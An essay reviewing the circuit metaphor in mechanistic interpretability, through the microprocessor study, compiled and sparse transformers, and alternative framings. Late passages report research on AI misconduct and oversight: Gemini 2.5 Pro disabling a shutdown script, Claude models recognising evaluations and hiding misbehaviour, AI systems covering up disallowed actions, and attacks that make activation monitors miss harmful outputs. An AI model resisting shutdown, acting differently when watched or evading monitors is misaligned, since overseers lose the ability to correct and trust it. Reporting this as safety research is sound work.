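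Compact proofs do best among the methods that Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare, because they reward accuracy and simplicity together. But nobody knows how to get useful guarantees from such proofs for much larger models.

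## The same methods tried on systems known to be circuits or programs

Removing the components that matter for one task often harms a language model's performance on other tasks almost as much. This would be evidence against the circuit metaphor only if a real circuit behaved differently. Researchers can check by trying the same methods on systems that people designed, or on networks trained to follow a known program.

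### A microprocessor running video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I. An Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

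"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the few hundred others stopped only one or two games. No transistor is specialised for a game. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two bits, and a game fails if it needs that operation. But a researcher might conclude from these results that some were "Donkey Kong transistors".

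Other methods were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six signals worked better, because some closely followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables in the processor, but finding them doesn't explain how it carries out an instruction.

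The chip is literally a circuit, yet 44 per cent of its transistors are necessary for every game. Li and Subramani's finding that language models' tasks depend on the same components is therefore what one might see in a real circuit with general-purpose parts. The "Donkey Kong transistors" show that it is also a mistake to assume that a part needed for only one task has that task as its function. Removing the components that only addition used did much more harm to addition than to other tasks, but that doesn't prove that addition is their function.

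### What critics replied

The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux objected that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as a chip could be, according to The Economist, quoted in a comment on Slashdot's *Neuroscience Can't Explain How a Microprocessor Works*. Jonas and Kording agreed that brains and processors differ greatly, but said many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts, and researchers can record or change any part.

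*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* concludes instead that it is hard to work out a process by examining the processor that runs it, so researchers first need a careful account of the behaviour. Jonas and Kording partly agreed. Starting a game takes many kinds of operation, and they thought removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

The results also depend on the size of the part studied. In the parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and finds that those with display problems share damage to the video card. The finding correctly locates the function but doesn't explain how the card works.

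Interpretability researchers can avoid some of these problems with activation patching, which Jonas and Kording didn't try on the chip. The microprocessor study is therefore mainly a warning about ablation and about labeling units by what they respond to. It also can't show that networks are circuits. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that an engineer could be satisfied with a module-by-module description of the chip, but that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules like this.

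The Transmitter's *Trading places* applies the warning to interpretability and adds that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even testing every pair of transistors in the 6502 would take about 6 million simulations per game.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

A closer comparison is a transformer whose program is known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. The other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

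One of the programs, which Miller and colleagues also used, reports what fraction of the letters so far are x:

1. Set is_x to 1 if the letter is x, and to 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Set frac_prevs to the average of is_x over the selected positions.

For the text "xacx", the program gives these values:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
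| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tracr works out which values each variable can take, then turns the first step into an MLP block and the other two into an attention head. It puts the MLP block before the head and gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. The stream has 14 dimensions here: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for frac_prevs. At the fourth letter, the head gives each of the four letters a weight of one quarter, so it writes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5 into the frac_prevs dimension.

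This network has readable variables because the compiler reserved space for them. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the residual stream, and found that the network did the task about as well with only six dimensions. When they compressed it to eight, the network mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables it needed and discarded letters that didn't affect the answer.

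A compressed sorting program followed its source code less closely. It sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, even though it was trained to match them. The original network used a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number. Gradient descent can therefore change how a compiled program stores a variable, and someone who relied on the source code would describe the new network incorrectly.

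### Looking for a circuit that is known to be there

Compiled transformers are unusually easy to study because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 transformers that are more realistic but still have known circuits. Eighty-five follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

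The researchers trained the transformer to give the same answers as the program under interchange interventions. Parts outside the intended circuit still affected the output, so the researchers also penalised the transformer whenever swapping one of those parts changed the answer.

They tested five methods of finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) did best. It patches connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference. EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that Li and Subramani also used, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. A simpler version of EAP-IG without integrated gradients did poorly, possibly because the networks' gradients were very small. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep, although earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference.

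Even ACDC did worse than three of the other methods on one network. If methods disagree about circuits that researchers built into a network, their disagreement about a large language model is weak evidence that the model has no circuit.

But these networks each do only one task, and their training forced the circuit to consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The circuits may also be imperfect, because setting parts outside them to zero sometimes changed the output. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, and that suits tests on these networks too, because a method that passes may still fail on a model trained on ordinary text.

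### Circuit tracing on a simple mechanism

Anthropic's researchers traced addition in Claude using a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests this method on GPT-2 small. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that together raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

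Goodfire found features that promote larger numbers, but they were less tidy than these neurons. One mainly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. A third promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

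It isn't clear that the tracing was at fault. Researchers have only partly worked out the "known" mechanism, and GPT-2's circuit for this task failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. Goodfire also chose the features using a single prompt, which makes it more likely that some of them apply only to the number 11.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports from a toy model with a known answer that transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps. Suppose a network first checks whether A and B are both true, then checks whether that result and C are both true. An accurate description has two active features when A, B and C are all true. A transcoder can instead use one feature that detects all three and writes the results of both steps at once. The output is still right, and the penalty on active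 features favours this solution, but the explanation omits the second step.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a similar check on a small language model trained on children's stories. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can be active at a time, and most of the neurons they examined have a recognisable meaning. They gave a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder as many features as the block has neurons and let only eight be active at a time, so either could in principle have copied the neurons exactly.

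The transcoder reproduced the block's output with an error of about 1 per cent, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest feature was only 0.71, and for the autoencoder it was 0.47. These methods can miss part of a network's structure even when the network has readable units and the method assumes the right number of them.

### Networks trained to have few connections

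Researchers can train networks that are easier to interpret instead of improving the methods. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

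The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. This closely resembles the way a program stores a value and looks it up.

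Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough. Two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02, so the model should fail to recognize nesting when the list is long. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the explanation predicted an error that a correct bracket-counting program wouldn't make.

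Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Some of the extra computation comes from training methods and software that could improve, but Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Leo Gao later wrote in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train new models is a downside, but the researchers accept it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

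### Small circuits that mislead

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) confirmed on simple English sentences that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search for these circuits can go wrong. Drori made up a nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the right word more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

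In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the circuits failed completely when both had the same gender, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. These circuits probably picked the opposite of the second person's gender. Some nodes also represented different things in the circuit and in the full model.

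Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. He also set the other parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which he thinks may give more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit is less open to this criticism because it correctly predicted how the full model would fail. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises a related concern about larger models (about 416 million parameters) that predict steps in formal proofs.

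### Whether ordinary networks contain such circuits

Gao and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find a readable way to close strings when the network has few connections. A dense network has no such restriction, so it may do the same task differently.

There is some evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. Dense models of similar ability also make errors on long lists, which would happen if they too average over brackets, though other mechanisms could have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The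 dense model therefore seems to have a variable for the type of quotation mark, but it may compute that variable differently.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained existing models, including GPT-2, to use fewer attention connections. On the indirect-object task and the task about years, the important heads and connections had a limited overlap with the original model's, though more than chance would predict. The extra training had partly reorganised the computation, so a readable circuit in the new model could be one that the original never used.

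The answer may also depend on whether one means a circuit's neurons or the weights connecting them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons in ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, so small sets of neurons may explain more than researchers had assumed, even without special training. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights have a clear explanation in sparse models and not in dense ones. An ordinary network may therefore have a small set of neurons that matter for a task without having interpretable connections between them.

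## Other ways to describe networks, and the research each favours

Researchers may be able to interpret single neurons in an ordinary network even where they can't interpret the connections between them. In that case, a circuit diagram might be the wrong thing to look for. Critics have instead proposed descriptions borrowed from physics, biology and neuroscience. These also make predictions, and some share the weaknesses of circuits.

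### Networks as complex systems

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes large AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up every neuron's contribution. If models are like this, explanations of single components will keep turning out to have exceptions, while patterns across many neurons should be more reliable.

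Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that a model can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp without leaving things out. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could explain the model, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model to do the same work. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the cases where a model does something dangerous.

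The modular addition network fits this argument, since a few lines of trigonometry describe it and one line of code could replace it. But the argument only rules out a short account of a whole model. Programmers can't keep a large program in mind either, but they can work on it by reading the part that matters for their problem. A language model also stores many facts, which nobody could compress much, but the procedure for looking them up might be short. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because someone who reads one part of a model can miss how other parts interfere with it, as they do in self-repair.

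Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend an alternative, representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers typically run a model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they ask for an honest answer or a lie, and use the average difference between the activations as a direction. They can then take the dot product of new activations with this direction to estimate how honest the model is being, or add the direction to the activations to make it more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have also made models more robust to attacks and made them unlearn dangerous knowledge. They add that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and take this as a sign that single components explain little.

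This approach drops the assumptions of separable parts and short algorithms, but it still assumes readable variables. A direction for honesty therefore has to pass the same tests as any other variable, since it could be a dormant pathway or a parasite feature. That possibility matters a lot to someone who reads the direction to find out whether a model is lying, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a more honest model.

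*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues that the behaviour of an advanced AI in its environment is probably computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it faster than by running the system. If so, only coarse models of the system could make robust predictions about new situations, and those predictions would be limited. But ordinary programs have the same problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, yet programmers still find bugs by reading code.

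### The Watt governor

Tim van Gelder, a critic of the systematicity argument, proposed a more radical alternative in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His main example was a device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine turning at a steady speed while its load and steam pressure varied. A program could do this by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to turn the throttle valve, turning it, and starting again.

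Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the valve through a linkage. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The angle θ of the arms changes according to

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

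where θ′ and θ″ are the angle's speed and acceleration, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gear ratio, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction in the hinges. The valve in turn affects ω, so the arms and the engine continuously change each other.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the two match only once the system has settled. Once it has, θ′ and θ″ are zero, so cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, the angle settles at about 38° when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second and at about 57° at 6. While the spindle speeds up from 5 to 6, the angle lags behind. If minds work like this, researchers should write equations for how a system's state changes, find the states where it settles, and work out what happens when something pushes it away from them, rather than look for symbols and steps.

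This works well for some recurrent networks. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is favourable. They found that a network's state stayed close to a line of points where it would remain if no more words came. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and its final position determined the verdict. This explains the behaviour without assigning a job to any unit. But a programmer would call the position on the line a running total, which is a variable. The philosopher William Bechtel made a similar reply about the governor in 1998, arguing that the angle does stand for the engine's speed because the valve depends on the angle to respond to that speed.

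Transformers resemble governors less than recurrent networks do. To predict one token, a transformer passes activations once through a fixed series of layers, and later layers can't affect earlier ones. Feedback begins only when a generated token is added to the model's input. The dynamical view may therefore help more with long outputs, in which a model can drift or repeat itself, than with the single predictions that most circuit research has studied.

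### Networks as organisms

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems as if they were organisms rather than technical artefacts. They recommend working out how a system's parts act together, which they think will help people anticipate its behaviour in unexplored contexts. They therefore use the comparison with biology to support mechanistic interpretability, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott use biology to argue against it. Olah and colleagues also had cells in mind when they introduced circuits, so the organism and circuit metaphors aren't entirely rivals.

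It does make one prediction that the program metaphor doesn't, which is that a part's history explains why it has its functions. Cammarata gives an example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". Later in training, it also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, compares this to a branch that sprouts smaller branches.

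In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on which activations are considered weak enough to ignore and on what counts as a single job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it examined, by its most generous measure. Better tools and different models probably account for much of the change, but such a large gap is also a reason to be careful with any single figure.

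Gradient descent differs from natural selection because it adjusts all the weights of one network instead of choosing among many individuals. Some people get around this by treating circuits as the things that compete, with the useful ones surviving training. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from this idea but came to doubt it because its predictions depend on what counts as a circuit. Biologists can usually tell where one animal ends and another begins, but nobody has an equally clear boundary for a circuit. The comparison with evolution therefore assumes we know where circuits begin and end, which ablation experiments have had trouble settling.

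### The quarrel over the brain as a computer

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), Romain Brette objected to the claim that neurons "code" for things like the location of a sound. Researchers usually mean that a neuron's activity varied with the location in their experiment. They can work out the location from the activity because they know what else they held constant, but the rest of the brain doesn't have that information, and a louder sound from a different place might produce the same activity. If Brette is right, labels based on correlation should fail in new contexts, as they did for neurons in BERT. He wanted researchers to pay more attention to what neural activity causes, including how an animal's actions change what it perceives.

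In a second paper, *Brains as Computers* (2022), Brette argued that a computer is a machine that someone can program. Anyone who says the brain is literally a computer therefore has to explain what its program is and who or what programs it. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap replied that year in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* that the two sides were using different definitions. To a computer scientist, a computer is any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function, and by that definition the brain is one. Most other people mean a manufactured device that processes its inputs in sequence, and the brain isn't much like that. Richards and Lillicrap suggested that researchers say which definition they are using and move on.

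A network can be a computer under the broad definition without having readable variables or a short algorithm, so calling it one doesn't help researchers choose a method. Brette's objection to coding is more useful because it has practical consequences, and researchers can address it more easily in a network than in a brain. They can change a single activation in many different contexts and check whether its effects fit its label each time.

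### Taking "circuit" literally

Other critics accept that networks are circuits and conclude that people can't understand them. Trained networks often work nearly as well when engineers store their numbers with only a few bits, so continuous values may matter mainly for training. A trained network would then be an enormous Boolean circuit, and mathematicians have struggled to analyse those. For decades, complexity theorists tried and failed to find a natural problem for which they could prove that the smallest circuit must grow much faster than the input. These critics think it is hopeless to look for a general method that could explain any network. They would rather choose one network that does something interesting, such as planning, and extract the part that does it.

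But those failed proofs had to cover every possible circuit for a problem, whereas an interpretability researcher studies one particular circuit and can run it as often as necessary. Understanding a given program is much easier than proving that no shorter program could do the same thing.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied a problem closer to the one researchers face. They asked how hard it is to tell whether an ordinary multilayer network contains a circuit of at most k neurons that, for one given input, produces the same output on its own. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit, but a method that always found one quickly could also quickly solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.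 The problem is harder still if the circuit has to work for every input. Many versions stay hard even if one limits features such as the size of the circuit, or accepts an approximate answer.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10^43 possible sets of heads. However, Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest searches are easy. Suppose a researcher removes the heads one by one in a fixed order. The model can do the task at the start but not at the end, so at some point removing one more head makes it fail. The researcher can find such a point with eight tests, by removing half the heads, checking whether the model still works, and repeating this on the half of the list where the change must be. The heads that remain just before the failure can do the task, and at least one of them is necessary, but there may be far more of them than the task needs.

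Results like these describe the hardest possible networks, including ones built to encode a hard problem. Trained networks may be much easier to search. Checking whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is also NP-complete, yet engineers regularly solve cases with millions of variables when they verify chip designs. On the other hand, training doesn't reward networks for being easy to search, and EAP-IG and RelP often picked different components for the same task. The proofs are a good reason to doubt that a published circuit is the smallest one, but not to prefer another description of networks, because finding a smallest sufficient part can be just as hard in a circuit that an engineer designed.

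### Structure that may not stay fixed

Most of these descriptions assume that a network keeps its structure after someone has explained it. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC) questions this. Interpretability researchers study weights and activations on the assumption that the architecture is fixed, along with the operating system and hardware it runs on. MoSSAIC's proponents worry that an advanced AI could disrupt any of these and so evade methods that rely on them. For example, a system might modify its own architecture, a model might rearrange its internal representations to escape scrutiny, or a group of AI systems might cause harm together although each is safe by itself. The paper proposes a framework for managing such changes, as a supplement to interpretability.

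There is evidence for a mild version of the problem. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful requests. They searched for inputs that would make the activations look harmless while the model still gave harmful answers. In some tests, the monitor's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, while the model still complied about 90 per cent of the time. A model can therefore behave the same way with quite different activations. However, the researchers caused these changes in the activations, and disguising the activations made the model worse at a harder task, writing database queries.

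The problem extends beyond circuits, since Bailey and colleagues' attacks also worked on the kind of direction that representation engineering relies on. It doesn't show that networks are unlike programs, because some computer viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, and analysts still study them as programs. Researchers have to repeat their tests after a model changes, whichever description they prefer.

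### Two laboratories change direction

Researchers stated early on that they aimed to read an entire network like a program. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared their work on transformers to turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code" (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). They hoped this would explain current safety problems and perhaps help people anticipate problems in future models. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on this aim, compared with 30 to 60 for the alternatives covered in its *Other interpretability*.

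Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, their own and others'. The obstacles they named included superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. They added that models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which most existing methods handle badly. The team now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress by whether they solve the problem. Nanda, Engels and colleagues thought the best argument for this approach was that it seemed to have more impact.

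In one of their examples, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, mainly because it had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers made a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8 per cent. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort put into them.

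In another case, the DeepMind team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it clearly that shutting down did, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model.

Anthropic's own team followed a year later, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but also gives reasons largely unrelated to that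 difficulty. Newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading it. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and researchers need to investigate why.

A network's activations can also be described in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both copies are rewarded more for better reconstructions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked such findings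 with other methods.

These checks matter because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the model might invent thoughts. It also argues that if interpretability research has to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, only the research that does so will survive, whether or not it produces any understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post made a similar point, that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

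### How far the metaphor is to blame

The podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". Two laboratories have changed direction, but this is weak evidence that their original metaphor was wrong, because several of their reasons for changing would apply even if networks were exactly like programs.

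| Reason for the change | Team | What it implies about the metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition and self-repair | Google DeepMind | Parts are harder to separate than in a typical program |
| Persistent errors of sparse autoencoders | Google DeepMind | Either variables are hard to read or the tool is poor |
| Long reasoning and use of tools | Google DeepMind | Little, since complicated programs are also hard to follow |
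| Less of the reasoning appears in the output | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Misbehaviour that needs investigating now | Anthropic | Nothing |

To blame the metaphor, one would have to show that researchers chose a project because they expected networks to be like programs, and that it failed because networks aren't. The work on sparse autoencoders comes closest. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on it, thinking it might provide a readable version of any activation, which is much like looking for a program's variables. But the team mostly blames the way it measured progress. It tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how small an error would be good enough. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but when it finally ran this practical test, they mostly didn't. It could have run the test much earlier without giving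 up the metaphor.

Cammarata thinks the field made the opposite mistake by giving up on neurons and circuits too soon. One reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders was a circuit in *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that network, InceptionV1, were readable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. If this is right, researchers may have wasted more effort because of the idea of superposition than because of the idea of circuits. Readable neurons wouldn't remove the other obstacles on the DeepMind team's list, though. testingthewaters also points out that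 the original motivation included unexpected behaviour in new situations, which a label that works on familiar text may not predict.

Poor statistics are another possible cause. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan tests 10,000 places, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear active by luck. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same weakness, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention an older case that has nothing to do with circuits. Maps meant to show which parts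 of an image matter to a classifier barely changed when researchers set some of its layers to random values. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as an uncertain estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. Researchers who describe networks as organisms or complex systems would need to do the same.

The search for circuits and variables also led to discoveries that researchers with purely practical aims might have missed, such as the gradual change behind grokking and the backup heads in GPT-2. The DeepMind team itself credits interpretability tools with revealing that models plan ahead and represent whether they know anything about a person or place. Even the correction to Claude Sonnet 4.5's test results relied on one assumption from the program metaphor, that a model keeps a quantity somewhere researchers can find and change it.
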